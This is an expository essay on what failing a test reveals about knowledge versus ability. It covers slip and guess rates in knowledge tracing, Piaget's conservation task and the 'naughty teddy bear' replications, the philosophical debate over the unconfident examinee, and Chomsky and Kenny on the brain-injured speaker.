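# What a failed test shows: failure to recall, lack of knowledge and lack of ability

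## How much a failed test lowers the chance that someone knows

Failing a test is evidence that a person lacks the knowledge or ability in question, but people also fail tests on things they know. For example, a chemistry exam asks for the symbol of potassium, and a student writes P instead of K. The student may never have learned the symbol, or may have learned it, been able to give it the evening before, and written the first letter of the word in a hurry. The written answer is the same in both cases. The difference hardly matters for the grade, but it matters a good deal to a teacher who must decide whether to go over the periodic table again.

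The same uncertainty arises outside schools. Philosophers meet it when they ask what knowing something requires, memory researchers when someone cannot recall a word that may still be stored in memory, and AI developers when a language model (an AI system that generates text) gets a question wrong. Noam Chomsky introduced the usual terms, *competence* and *performance*, in linguistics in 1965. Competence is the underlying knowledge or ability that a test should measure, and performance is what the person or system does on a particular occasion. A *slip* is a failure on an item by a student who has the competence, and a *guess* is a pass by a student who lacks it, whether or not it felt like guessing.

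Firestone (2020) points out in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* that native English speakers sometimes say "I swimmed yesterday". They also lose track of sentences with clauses nested inside clauses. They still know how to conjugate "swim", but their attention lapsed or the sentence overloaded their working memory. By contrast, an English speaker who cannot follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

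An infant's failure is harder to interpret. Babies drop their favourite toys without apparent concern, which might mean that they do not know unsupported objects fall, or only that they have poor control of their hands. Hand control is here an *auxiliary demand*, something a test requires besides the competence it is supposed to measure. Psychologists removed this demand by showing infants puppet shows in which objects either rested on a surface or floated in mid-air, and the infants stared longer at the floating ones. Firestone concludes that they knew about gravity all along. That may be a little hasty, since staring at an odd event could take less knowledge than predicting where a toy will land. Even so, the dropped toys are now only weak evidence that infants do not know unsupported objects fall.

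The puppet shows are an example of *elicitation*, which is any change to the prompt, format, tools, computation or training meant to bring out a competence already present. When elicitation also fails, the original failure looks like stronger evidence that the competence is missing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, but they also have the wrong vocal tract for it. Researchers therefore raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with human parents and taught him American Sign Language. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never acquired the syntax. He was only one animal, but his vocal tract could not explain this failure.

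Firestone proposes the same practice for comparisons between people and machines. Image-recognition networks had confidently labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", but they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from labels on that list, their choices agreed with the networks' more often than chance would produce, even though the networks' labels had seemed to prove that they see nothing as people do. Other differences remained when people and networks had the same options. Kim and colleagues trained nine networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. Both people and networks had the same two answers to choose from, but all nine networks stayed at or near chance on a task that people find trivial.

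### The arithmetic of one failure

How far a failure should lower one's estimate is a matter of arithmetic once three quantities are on the table. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the student knows the answer. Let *s* be the slip rate, the probability that a student who knows it fails, and *g* the guess rate, the probability that a student who does not know it passes. A student can fail by knowing and slipping, which has probability *s·p*, or by not knowing and not guessing right, which has probability (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*). The probability that a student who failed knows the answer all the same is the share of slips among all failures:

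P(knows | fails) = *s·p* / (*s·p* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *p*))

Suppose that half of 1,000 students know the answer to a question with four options, so that *p* = 0.5, and that a blind guess succeeds a quarter of the time. If the slip rate is 0.1, 50 of the 500 who know the answer fail, along with 375 of the 500 who do not. Slips then make up about 12% of the 425 failures. If the slip rate is 0.5 instead, perhaps because the wording is confusing, 250 of the 625 failures are slips, or 40%. The students, their knowledge and the wrong answers could be the same in both cases.

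The probability after a failed test also depends on the starting estimate. If a teacher is 90% sure that a student knows the material, one failure leaves the probability at about 55%, even at a slip rate of 0.1.

These parameters come from educational measurement. Corbett and Anderson (1994), in *Knowledge tracing*, used them in a model of how students acquire skills, which computer tutors can update after every answer. *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (Van de Sande, 2013) gives the same update after a wrong answer, then adjusts for the chance that the student learns the skill before the next question. According to the tutorial *KT Learning Lab 1*, Corbett and Anderson kept slip rates below 0.1 and guess rates below 0.3, partly because higher rates seemed improbable, but Baker, Corbett and Aleven later required only that each stay below 0.5. The example above uses the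 two slip limits as its slip rates, so the difference between 12% and 40% roughly reflects the choice between two respectable modelling assumptions.

A failure multiplies the odds that the student knows by *s*/(1 − *g*). If *s* + *g* = 1, the multiplier is 1 and failing carries no information. If *s* + *g* is greater than 1, failing *raises* the estimate. Van de Sande excludes this case from the model, which is sensible for a tutoring program, but a badly written question could produce it by causing only the students who know enough to see a complication in it to fail.

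Estimating *s* and *g* is harder, because even a large class's average results do not determine them. Beck and Chang noticed in 2007 that different combinations of guess rate and initial knowledge produce exactly the same average results, and van de Sande uses the equations to show why. With a slip rate of 0.05 and a class that gets 53% right at the first attempt, the equations fit equally well if 56% of students knew the skill and nobody guessed, if 36% knew it and the guess rate was 0.3, or if 8% knew it and the guess rate was 0.5. The average learning curve afterwards is also identical in all three cases. Individual students' sequences of right and wrong answers can distinguish between these cases, but only on the assumption that each slip is independent of the others.

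### Failing again and again

When someone fails repeatedly, the conclusion depends mostly on that assumption. If slips are independent, their probabilities multiply, and so do the probabilities of failing to guess right. In the example with a slip rate of 0.5, the probability that the student knows falls from 40% after one failure to about 12% after five and under 2% after ten. Five failures on the confusing question lower the probability about as much as one failure on the clear question.

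Repeated failures may instead have a single cause. Suppose that, on a question with no options to guess from, 40% of those who know the answer misread the instructions every time, while the rest slip independently on one try in six. The overall slip rate is still 0.5. Starting again from even odds, one failure lowers the probability of knowledge to 33% and a second lowers it to 29%. Further failures leave it at about 29%, because nearly everyone who knows the answer but has failed twice is misreading the instructions and will keep doing so.

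By the rule of three, a statistical shortcut, if *n* independent tries all fail, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/*n*. No success in 100 tries therefore puts the bound at about 3%. If *q* is the probability of success on any one try, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest *q* that is still reasonably compatible with such a run. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *q* the logarithm of 1 − *q* is close to −*q*, so *q* is about 3/*n*. For short runs the shortcut is slightly too high. After ten failures it gives 30%, while the exact figure is 26%.

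The bound applies to *q*, the person's success rate on this question in this format under these conditions, not to the probability that the person knows the answer. A student who misreads the instructions a hundred times has a success rate near zero with those instructions but may have one near 100% with better ones.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, make this point more generally about benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing machine-learning models. Under suitable sampling conditions, a score supports a conclusion about performance on further cases of the same kind. Any broader conclusion needs extra assumptions, which researchers should state and defend. One of their cases is the Fragile Families Challenge, in which researchers used many models to predict how young people's lives would turn out, and all the models did poorly. Some researchers wondered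 whether life outcomes are unpredictable. But the models all used the same data, so they could all have failed because the sample was too small or lacked the features that matter, and the number of failed models does little to rule this out.

### Changing the test

Repeating a test cannot expose an obstacle that every repetition shares, so the natural next step is to change the test. The best-known attempt changed a test of young children's understanding of number. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget held that children under about seven lack the logical operations needed for conservation, his term for understanding that a quantity stays the same when only its appearance changes. In his number task, a child looks at two rows of counters and agrees that they have the same number. The experimenter then spreads one row out and asks again. Young children typically say that the rows now differ.

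In 1974 James McGarrigle and Margaret Donaldson suggested that the experimenter was misleading the children. An adult who deliberately stretches a row and then repeats a question seems to be asking about the length, which has just changed. *Modeling the child's development of cardinality* (Cara, 1990) describes how they tested this idea. In the standard version, the experimenter said "Now watch" and lengthened a row. In the other version, a "naughty teddy bear" escaped from its box and disarranged the counters, to the experimenter's apparent dismay. The experimenter asked the same question in both versions: were there more here, or more here, or were they both the same?

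Eighty children took both versions. With the bear, 54 of them (67.5%) said the rows were still equal, compared with 33 (41%) with the experimenter. Across four tasks, which also covered length and unequal rows, the rates of correct answers were 71.9% and 33.7%. The order of the versions affected the results, so the children's first attempts give the cleanest comparison. Of those who began with the bear, 80% answered correctly, compared with 35% of those who began with the standard version.

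Other experimenters have found the gap many times, though its size varies. In a repeat with 20 children, reported in the video journal JoVE, the figures were 62% with the bear and 12% without. Instead of using the bear, Light, Buckingham and Robbins had children prepare for a game with two equal amounts of pasta shells. They then pretended to notice that one container had a dangerously sharp edge and poured its shells into a wider one. Cara reports that 70% of the children said the amounts were still equal, against 5% in the traditional task.

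The bear may have removed an auxiliary demand and revealed an understanding that children already had, in which case Piaget's children were slipping. But a child who had paid no attention to the counters would also say "the same". Save My Exams' *Development of Conservation (AQA GCSE Psychology)*, a revision guide, credits Moore (1986) with the objection that the bear distracted the children, who did not notice that anything had moved. If they merely repeated their earlier answer, they passed without showing any understanding of conservation, and the bear raised the guess rate.

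The pass rates don't show which of these readings is correct. Each row of the table below reproduces the 35% and 80% from the first attempts, to the nearest percentage point. The values in the table are illustrative, not measured.

| What the bear did | Children who understand | Slip and guess rates, standard version | Slip and guess rates, with the bear | Share of those failing the standard version who understand |
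|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removed slips only | 80% | 0.56 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 69% |
| Added guesses only | 35% | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.69 | 0% |
| Both | 50% | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.7 | 31% |

The pattern in the row where both rates change seems the most plausible, whatever the true numbers are. In that row, the new format more than doubles the pass rate, but a pass becomes much weaker evidence that a child understands conservation. 86% of the children who pass the standard version understand it, compared with only 56% of those who pass the version with the bear.

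Asking children for their reasons can help identify guesses. Neilson, Dockrell and McKechnie did this in 1983 with 128 children. Judged by their answers alone, 80% passed with the bear and 34% without. When a pass also required a proper justification, such as that nobody had added or removed anything, the pass rate with the bear fell to 25%, and the bear's advantage disappeared. This is serious evidence against the simple story of hidden competence, but it is not decisive, because explaining oneself to an adult is itself a heavy auxiliary demand at the age of four. McGarrigle and Donaldson had deliberately left justifications out because they feared the extra conversation would influence what the children did next. Requiring reasons probably has the opposite effect to the bear, lowering the guess rate and raising the slip rate.

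Cara doubts that the two versions of the task test a single competence. After the bear disturbs the counters, a child can simply compare the rows as they are now, and some children did this by counting the counters or putting them back in line. The standard version asks the child to relate the rows as they are now to the rows as they were before, which is more complicated. A child might well manage the simpler comparison without yet having the general principle. Cara also repeats Larsen's 1977 complaint that claims of masked competence are unfalsifiable, since a failure can always be blamed on some other factor. That complaint applies only when nobody specifies the factor. McGarrigle and Donaldson did specify it, so their claim can be tested further. For example, the bear could sometimes take a counter away. Children who are following the number should then stop saying "the same", while children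 who are only watching the bear should keep saying it.

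## The examinee who answers correctly but believes it is a guess

Some children in the teddy bear task may have passed without understanding anything. Since the 1960s, philosophers have argued about a nearly opposite case, an examinee who answers correctly but believes he is guessing.

The case matters in epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, because of an old assumption that knowing something requires believing it. On the standard analysis, a person knows something only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. Many philosophers add a fourth condition, but few question the one about belief. Keith Lehrer named the assumption the *entailment thesis* in 1968. According to Moon, in *Knowledge and Belief*, the most influential argument for it is rarely stated: whenever someone clearly knows something, that person clearly believes it too. A single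 good counterexample could defeat this argument.

### Jean, Kate and the year 1603

Rose and Schaffer (2012), in *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, trace the case to a 1952 remark by A. D. Woozley. He observed that if knowing requires being sure, oral examiners have credited many candidates with knowledge they did not have. The remark concerns certainty, and an unsure candidate may still believe the answer. Woozley also seems to have been undecided about whether knowing requires being sure, since *Is the Definition of Knowledge Circular?* quotes a definition of his that includes this condition.

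In 1966 Colin Radford developed the remark into a full case to argue that knowledge does not require belief. In the version Ambardekar gives in *Why Knowledge Might Not Entail Belief*, Tom quizzes a French Canadian called Jean, who sincerely says he knows no English history. Jean needs prompting, hesitates, and is fairly certain his answers are wrong. He gets five out of ten right, including the year of Queen Elizabeth's death, 1603. He has forgotten ever learning such things, and when Tom tells him 1603 is right, he supposes he may have picked it up on a Shakespeare course. Radford held that Jean knew the date but did not believe it.

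More recent writers usually discuss a tidier version from Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's *Knowing That P Without Believing That P* (2011). Kate has studied hard for a history exam and recited a date to a friend a few hours earlier. She is relieved to find that the last question is about that date. Then the teacher announces that one minute remains. Kate panics and tries to remember the date, but can't. She decides she will have to guess, and writes "1603".

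Both examinees give a right answer without confidence. People discussing them tend to confuse this with two other situations. In the first, Kate would have written nothing and then remembered the date in the corridor. Her answer would have been blocked for a minute, like a word on the tip of the tongue, and her failure would have been a slip. In the second, she would have written nothing and never remembered the date. Kate's actual story combines a short block with an unconfident answer, which may be one reason why people describe it so differently. An unconfident answer still gives the teacher the right date on paper. If the block is temporary, the evidence that she knew the date comes later, and if she never remembers it, the only evidence is that she once studied it.

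### The argument for knowledge without belief

Radford's argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Jean gives the right answer because he once learned it, and not by luck.
2. Someone who gives a right answer for that reason remembers it.
3. Someone who remembers a fact knows it.
4. Jean does not believe that Elizabeth died in 1603.

If all four claims are true, Jean knows something he does not believe. In 1990, Radford summarized the middle of the argument as "He remembers, so he knows."

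The safety of the first step depends on Tom's prompts. If Jean had one chance in twenty of hitting any given answer by luck, the probability of getting at least five out of ten right would be about 1 in 16,000. If the prompts narrowed each question to four options, it would be about 8%. Even a score that ruled out luck overall would not show which of the five answers Jean had learned. Kate's story avoids most of this problem because she did learn the date. She could still have blanked completely and hit on 1603 by chance, so Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel also assume that her answer comes from the right kind of trace of her earlier learning.

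Another 1966 paper, *Remembering*, by C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher, supported the second step. They imagine a painter who sets out to paint an imaginary scene. He paints a farmyard in detail and believes he made it up, but his parents recognise it as one he saw once as a child. Martin and Deutscher conclude that he was remembering the farmyard while believing that he was imagining it. On their account, this was remembering because the childhood experience left a trace that helped cause the painting.

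Without that connection, a person who accurately describes a past experience is not remembering it. Martin and Deutscher also imagine a man who sees a car accident and later loses all memory of it. If a stage hypnotist who has never heard of the accident then happens to give him beliefs that match it, the man still does not remember it. Similarly, a student who learned 1603, lost all memory of it and then hit on it by luck would be guessing.

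The painter example gives less support to the third step. He remembers the farmyard, but it sounds odd to say that he knew, before his parents spoke, that there had been such a place. Radford could reply that Jean remembers *that* Elizabeth died in 1603, and that remembering a fact, unlike remembering a scene, requires knowing it. Many philosophers would agree. But then a trace can guide what a person produces without being a memory of a fact, and Radford still needs a reason to think that Jean's trace, unlike the painter's, is such a memory.

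Ambardekar also argues that Jean's doubts count against his knowing the answers, whether or not he has good reason for them. If he does, that reason undermines whatever evidence he has. If he does not, his doubt is irrational and may be a symptom of a deeper fault that makes it implausible to credit him with knowledge. The first objection seems to apply to Jean, who recalls no lessons and so has little reason to trust a date that pops into his head. The second is much weaker against Kate, because a minute of panic is little evidence of a deep fault in her thinking. This is another reason Kate is the better example for Radford's purposes.

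Lehrer accepted the fourth step, that Jean lacks the belief, and concluded that Jean does not know the date either. His 1968 proof is roughly as follows. A person who does not believe the date does not believe that he knows it. A person who does not believe that he knows it does not know that his answer is correct, even when it is. A person who does not know that his answer is correct does not know the date. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel object that the proof begs the question, and the problem seems to be the last premise. Radford claims that Jean knows the date without knowing that his answer is correct, so nobody who finds the example convincing will accept that premise.

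David Armstrong replied in 1969 that Jean's was not "one of those clear cases" against which philosophers can test an analysis. He thought they should first build a theory of knowledge and belief on firmer evidence, and then see what it implies about Jean. Armstrong also suggested that Jean might hold two conflicting beliefs, that Elizabeth died in 1603 and that she did not, and that people mistake the second belief for the absence of the first. This fits Jean, who is fairly certain that he is wrong, better than it fits Kate, who has no view against 1603 and just cannot recall the date. Radford answered in 1988 that "perhaps it is a clear case", but by then most of the participants had left the debate.

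### Asking people who are not philosophers

Both sides thought the question depended partly on what ordinary English speakers would say, but nobody had asked them until Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel did. They offered passers-by on the University of Wisconsin-Madison campus a candy bar for filling in a short questionnaire. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question, either whether the character knew a certain fact or whether the character believed it. Thirty people answered each version.

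| Story | What happens | "Knows" | "Believes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconfident examinee | Kate writes the right date and takes it for a guess | 87% | 37% |
| Absent-minded driver | Ben has read that a bridge is closed, but drives towards it, absorbed in his music | 67% | 50% |
| Prejudiced professor | Juliet has good evidence that student athletes are as capable as others, and says so, but treats them as less intelligent | 63% | 23% |
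| Freaked-out movie-watcher | Jamie, after a film in which aliens hatch in taps, shouts when a friend turns on a tap | 83% | 30% |
| Self-deceived husband | Tim has seen plenty of evidence of his wife's affair and insists that there is none | 87% | 67% |

Across all five stories, 77% attributed knowledge and 41% attributed belief. The difference was statistically significant for the examinee, the professor and the movie-watcher. The differences for the other two stories were in the same direction, but with thirty people in each group they could be due to chance.

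People may avoid "believes" when the stronger word "knows" is true, as they avoid saying that someone ate some of the cake when she ate all of it. To test this, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel wrote a version in which Kate puts down 1613. She cannot know a false date, so people had no stronger word to prefer, yet only 27% said that she believed it. But when asked whether Kate *thought* that Elizabeth had died in 1603, 77% said yes. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel suggest that some people took "thought" to mean "guessed" or "suspected". That may be right, but "think" is the everyday word for much of what philosophers call belief, so the result leaves some doubt about what the 37% measures. Mark Phelan independently repeated the Kate versions and got a lower figure for "thought", 50%.

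Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel aimed to show that Radford's view is not obviously counterintuitive, so defenders of the entailment thesis need to argue for it. They do not treat these results as settling what knowledge is. They also answer Armstrong's complaint about unclear cases. If one theory predicts that people will find a certain kind of case unclear, and a rival theory predicts that they will not, the unclarity is evidence for the first theory.

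The theory they have in mind comes from Gilbert Ryle, who wrote in 1949 that "know" is a capacity verb and "believe" a tendency verb. A juggler may have the capacity to juggle six balls and still drop them on most attempts. On this account, knowing a fact takes only the capacity to use the information, while believing it takes some consistency in using it. All five characters have the capacity, but their tendencies are mixed, which would make them borderline cases of belief. In the terms used here, knowledge is then a competence, and belief depends partly on how regularly that competence shows in performance.

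### Rose and Schaffer's reply

Rose and Schaffer agree that Kate knows the date, and argue that she also believes it. They distinguish *occurrent* belief, a thought that someone is consciously endorsing, from *dispositional* belief, information available to the mind for endorsement. Most adults have known since childhood that 7 + 5 = 12, even while asleep, but only occasionally endorse it consciously. If knowledge required occurrent belief, people would know almost nothing at any given moment. The entailment thesis must therefore concern dispositional belief. Everything in the story that suggests Kate lacks belief, such as her blank mind and her feeling that she is guessing, concerns occurrent belief.

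An obvious objection is that someone disposed to endorse a date should do so when a teacher asks for it, and Kate did not. Rose and Schaffer answer with a comparison from Mark Johnston. A carefully packaged glass does not break when struck, but it is still fragile, because the packaging only masks its disposition to break. They argue that Kate's panic masks her belief in the same way. They give two further reasons to think she has the belief. She stored the date when she studied, and a minute of panic has presumably not erased it. She also wrote the right year, presumably not by accident.

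Rose and Schaffer predicted that people would attribute belief to Kate once they understood "believe" in the dispositional sense. This prediction is itself about competence and performance, since ordinary speakers who have the concept of dispositional belief should use it correctly when nothing in the question misleads them. Rose and Schaffer first asked the same people both questions about the original story and replicated the earlier result, with 18 of 35 people saying that Kate knew the date and did not believe it. They then asked whether Kate still believed the date in the sense of having it stored away, even if she couldn't recall it at that moment. This time, 28 of 46 people (61%) said that she both knew and believed it, and 9 said that she knew it without believing it.

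This change of wording has the same weakness as some of the changes to children's tests. It may have brought out a concept people already had, or it may have given them a definition to apply. The philosopher Joshua Knobe raised a version of this worry with Rose and Schaffer, who then tried a subtler change. They added a student called Dave, who had studied with Kate and was asleep in bed during the exam, and asked about his beliefs first. Since a sleeper endorses nothing consciously, a reader who attributes a belief to Dave must be using the dispositional sense, and may carry it over to Kate. Dave believed the date, according to 83% of respondents. When asked about Kate in the original wording, 25 of 53 people now said she both knew and believed, while 10 said she knew without believing.

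The experiment with Dave is the more convincing of the two, but its result is less clear. The most common answer, that Kate had both knowledge and belief, was given by 47%, which is not a majority. The share attributing belief to her rose from 40% to 58%, but the share attributing knowledge fell from 80% to 66%, so the two answers agreed more often partly because more people denied both. In a third version, which asked whether Kate was "disposed to believe" the date, 55% attributed both. The movie-watcher story gave similar results, with 63% attributing both when the question explained the sense of "believe" and 54% when the story included a sleeper.

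Rose and Schaffer had a different explanation for the case of Juliet, the prejudiced professor. They suspected that disapproving of Juliet makes people more likely to say that she knows better. They replaced her with an absent-minded professor who thinks it is Saturday but goes through her Wednesday routine. The share of people who said that the professor knew without believing fell from 62% to 28%. The two stories differ in many ways besides the professors' morals, so disapproval is only one possible explanation for the drop.

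Both camps agree that Kate had the date stored, that panic kept her from retrieving it normally, and that she felt no conviction when she wrote it down. They disagree about whether to call the stored information a belief. Baumann (2019), in *Knowledge Requires Belief*, takes a middle position, distinguishing the notion of belief as such from the notion of belief that knowledge requires. The two often differ in how much conviction they involve. Whichever usage is best, Kate already has the date stored, which gives her teacher a reason not to go over the Tudors with her again.

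In Ambardekar's own example, Saraswati has no stored date to recall, because her textbooks never gave the year of Elizabeth's death. One said that Elizabeth died in the year the "Father of New France" sailed to Canada, and another that Samuel de Champlain sailed there a year before a treaty of 1604. Saraswati works out that they are probably the same man and writes down 1603, but suspends judgement until she can check. Rose and Schaffer infer that Kate has an unconscious belief because her success would otherwise be unexplained. Saraswati's success needs no such explanation, because she consciously reasoned her way to the year. Ambardekar holds both that Saraswati's evidence was just sufficient for knowledge and that she was right to suspend judgement. It is hard to be sure of the first claim while accepting the second.

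### An examinee who remembers perfectly and has little reason to trust it

Kate had a good source and poor access to what she had learned from it. Holguín (2021), in *Knowledge by Constraint*, describes an examinee with the reverse problem. Peggy and Pete have each bought an answer sheet from a corrupt teaching assistant and memorised it. Just before the exam, the assistant tells them that one of the sheets is for a different exam, that he does not know which, and that the two disagree on every question. The first question is when the Berlin Wall fell. Peggy's sheet gives 1989, and Pete's gives 1991.

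It seems natural for Peggy to say, "If my answer sheet is good, then I know what the answer is", or "One of us knows." Her sheet is the good one, so it seems to follow that she knows the answer, although she has no more than an even chance of being right and would not assert that the answer is 1989. Holguín can make her evidence arbitrarily weak. The same remarks sound natural even with a thousand students, a thousand different sheets and a thousand possible answers, where Peggy's chance of being right is one in a thousand. If the remarks are literally true, knowledge requires neither belief nor justification in the usual sense.

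Holguín uses cases outside exams to answer the most tempting reply, that in exams "knows the answer" just means "can give the right answer". In one case, two colleagues receive different room numbers for a meeting and learn that one number is wrong, but it is still natural to say that one of them knows where to go. In another, closer to the painter's, Joan and Megan take part in a drug trial in which one of them gets a placebo and the other a drug that gives her false memories of the previous day. Joan seems to remember eating fish for dinner. She cannot tell whether the memory is real, but the experimenters, who know that she got the placebo, can say that she remembers what she had.

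These examples show that the usage is widespread, but not quite that "know" refers to the same thing here as in other settings. Holguín's own theory is that what "know" requires varies with the context. He also grants that many people find "Peggy knows that the answer is 1989" less natural than "Peggy knows what the answer is". The difference matters in practice for a test, because a correct answer from Peggy is strong evidence that she memorised the right sheet but does little to show that she could tell a right answer from a wrong one.

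### When the examinee writes nothing

All of these cases include a right answer, or at least an answer ready to give. Suppose instead that Kate hands in her paper with the last line blank.

Radford then loses most of his evidence. In his account, people remember when they can give the right answers, and do give them, because they once learned them. If the date comes back to Kate in the corridor, he can say that she could have given it all along. If it never comes back, he has no reason to say that she knew it. For Lehrer, whether she knew the date depends on whether she still believed it while her mind was blank. If she did not, she knew it at breakfast, did not know it at the end of the exam, and knew it again in the corridor, which is strange but not impossible. Armstrong would presumably find a blank line even less clear than a hesitant answer, and would wait for a theory before deciding.

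Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel can allow that Kate knew the date even though she produced nothing, since someone can have an ability without being able to exercise it at a given moment. Rose and Schaffer can say that she both knew and believed it for as long as the information stayed stored despite her panic. But they can no longer point to a correct answer that looked like a lucky guess, and have to rely on her studying and on the expectation that she would recover. On Martin and Deutscher's account, she was not remembering the date, because she gave no answer that her memory trace could have helped produce, although the trace may have been intact. Holguín's case depends on the examinee having an answer more than any of the others, because if Peggy had forgotten what her sheet said, it would no longer sound right for her to say that she knows the answer if the sheet is good.

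A teacher cannot inspect a memory trace and has to work with probabilities. Suppose that nobody guesses a date correctly by luck, and that students who know a date fail to produce it 20% of the time when they are short of time. If the teacher was 95% sure that Kate knew the date, because her friend heard her recite it that morning, a blank answer lowers this to 79%. If the teacher was 10% sure that Jean knew a particular date, a blank lowers this to about 2%. If Kate leaves the line blank again the next morning, when she has plenty of time and would fail to produce a date she knows perhaps 2% of the time, the probability that she knows it drops to about 7%. Even then, she might have known it during the exam and forgotten it overnight.

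## The speaker who loses the use of English and regains it

Kate could not recall one date for about a minute. In *Rules and Representations* (1980), Noam Chomsky imagined a much larger failure. A man who speaks English suffers a brain injury that leaves his language centres undamaged but stops him from using them. He can no longer speak English, understand it or even think in it. Later the effects of the injury wear off, and his English returns without new lessons or exposure. Chomsky's answer was that the man still knew English in the meantime.

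Chomsky was arguing against a view held by many followers of Ludwig Wittgenstein, that knowing a language is just being able to use it. For Chomsky, a speaker's grammar is a system of rules in the mind, and ultimately in the brain, which helps cause what the speaker says. On the opposing view, the rules in a linguist's grammar may do no more than predict what people say.

### Chomsky's argument and Kenny's reply

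The argument has three premises:

1. The man knew English throughout the injury.
2. During the injury, he did not have the ability to use English.
3. If knowing English were the same thing as having the ability to use it, he could not have had one without the other.

It follows that knowing English is something other than the ability to use it.

The main support for the first premise is the way the man's English returns. Chomsky made this clearer in *Language and Problems of Knowledge*, a 1986 lecture in Madrid, by replacing the injury with Parkinson's disease. Smith loses all ability to speak and understand, and the drug L-Dopa restores it. (The example only has to be possible, so it didn't matter to Chomsky whether the drug really does this.) If Smith had lost his knowledge completely, it would be a mystery why he regained English and not Japanese. A Japanese speaker in the same condition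 would regain Japanese from the same dose, so something specific to each language must have survived. One could say that Smith lost his knowledge and kept something else, but Chomsky replies that a theory of language should then study this "something else". That seems right, and it makes the first premise hard to reject.

Anthony Kenny, a philosopher sympathetic to Wittgenstein, disputed the second premise in 1984. He agreed that the injured man still knew English, but thought we could equally say that the man kept the ability to speak it and was temporarily unable to exercise it. The man was going to use English again without relearning it, so it is natural to say that he kept the ability in the meantime. Kenny thought that the concepts of knowing English and of being able to use it have "exactly the same fuzzy edges", and that the example does not separate them.

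Tsohatzidis (2020), in *Grammars as objects of knowledge*, shows that if the second premise is only that the man could not *exercise* his ability, the conclusion no longer follows. Chomsky needs to add that people have an ability only when they can exercise it.

In 1988 Chomsky answered that Kenny had invented a second concept of ability and given it all the properties of knowledge. In the Madrid lecture he called this concept "K-ability". Knowledge is K-ability, but only because Kenny has defined K-ability that way. Chomsky also described Jones, who takes a course in public speaking. His ability to speak improves although he learns nothing new about English, so his knowledge and his K-ability both stay the same. This second example is weaker, because Jones may have gained a further ability, such as holding an audience's attention, while his ability to speak English did not change.

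### Having an ability and being able to exercise it

Tsohatzidis answers the charge of invention by arguing that everyone distinguishes between having an ability and exercising it, not only those defending this theory of knowledge. Footballers cannot play and orchestral conductors cannot conduct in their sleep, but nobody thinks that they lose their skills every night. If they did, they would have to regain in an instant each morning skills that originally took them years of training.

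Chomsky had already accepted part of this. In Madrid he said that a swimmer whose arms and legs are tied still has the ability to swim, but that the patient's case is entirely different. The sleepers therefore refute a more general claim than his. They are still a problem for him, because sleep is much more like the injury than ropes are. Sleep stops the conductor by changing the state of the brain, while ropes leave the swimmer's brain as it was. Chomsky would have to explain why the conductor keeps an ability overnight but the patient loses one for a month. He could reply that sleep is normal and passes by itself, but the injury also passed by itself.

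His appeal to the normal meaning of "ability" does not help much either. In *Actuality Entailments and the Conditional Analysis*, Boylan and Schultheis discuss the sentence "Luc was able to lift the suitcase last night". On one common reading it implies that Luc lifted the suitcase, and on another it does not. The injured man was certainly not able to speak English in the first sense, but he may have been able to in the second.

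Philosophers of ability usually distinguish *specific* from *general* abilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), a trained tennis player standing at the service line with a racquet and ball has the specific ability to serve, because everything she needs is in place. Miles from any court and without a racquet, she has only the general ability. The injured man lacks the specific ability to speak English, and Kenny claims that he keeps the general one. However, the man's obstacle is internal, while the tennis player's are external. Kadri Vihvelin allows for internal obstacles. She says that people may have a general ability while temporarily failing to meet its internal requirements, provided that they usually meet them. That proviso suits a man who is ill for a month better than one who is ill for thirty years.

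Kenny's reply therefore succeeds as a defence, because it shows that this example does not separate knowledge from ability. It does not show that they are the same thing. A retired ski instructor who is no longer physically capable of skiing is a harder case for him. She may still know how to ski, and can show it by teaching others, although she will never ski again. Some philosophers reply that she keeps the ability in the sense that she would succeed in suitable circumstances, even if those never arise. If the suitable circumstances have to include a healthier body, Chomsky's complaint about invented senses of "ability" has more force.

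An ability and its exercise are also distinct from the physical structure that underlies the ability. In *To Mind via Syntax*, an earlier lecture on Chomsky, Kenny distinguished a thermostat's ability to regulate temperature from the physical structure that gives it this ability. The structure has parts, but it is unclear what it would mean for the ability to have parts. Kenny and Chomsky can agree that the patient's brain structures survived and that he could not use them. The fact that he regained English and not Japanese is good evidence for such structures, but it does not show that they contain grammatical rules, as Chomsky's larger theory requires. A cyclist who recovers her balance after an injury has also kept something in her brain, but it need not be a set of rules for cycling.

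### A child who never uses any language

Tsohatzidis also gives a counter-case. A child of English-speaking parents suffers brain damage a few weeks after birth. The damage prevents any use of language, even in thought, though the brain otherwise grows normally, and the child dies on its tenth birthday. Tsohatzidis thinks it obvious that this child never knew English, even if a post-mortem found language centres as well developed as anyone else's. He argues that Chomsky would have to disagree, because Chomsky identifies knowledge of a language with those structures.

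Chomsky can avoid this problem because, on his account, a child's language faculty develops into English or Japanese depending on the speech the child hears. A child who has never understood a word may have had no English for the faculty to develop from, and in that case Chomsky can also deny that the child knew English.

Suppose instead that the child's brain had acquired the same structures as an English speaker's. On the tenth birthday, the child recovers and immediately asks for a piece of cake in fluent English. We would then be tempted to say that the child had known English for some time. The verdict on the original case may therefore depend largely on the lack of evidence of knowledge. A defender of the ability view could accept this and say that the child had an ability it had never used.

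According to Chomsky, Kenny also held that if the injured man had never recovered, he would have lacked the ability to speak English while he was ill. This is hard to accept. Two patients could have identical injuries, and one could recover on Friday while the other dies in a fire on Thursday. Their brains were in the same condition on Wednesday, so it would be odd if only one of them still had the ability that day. It is better to treat the recovery as evidence about what the patient had on Wednesday than as part of what it means to have the ability.

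### Would they succeed if they tried?

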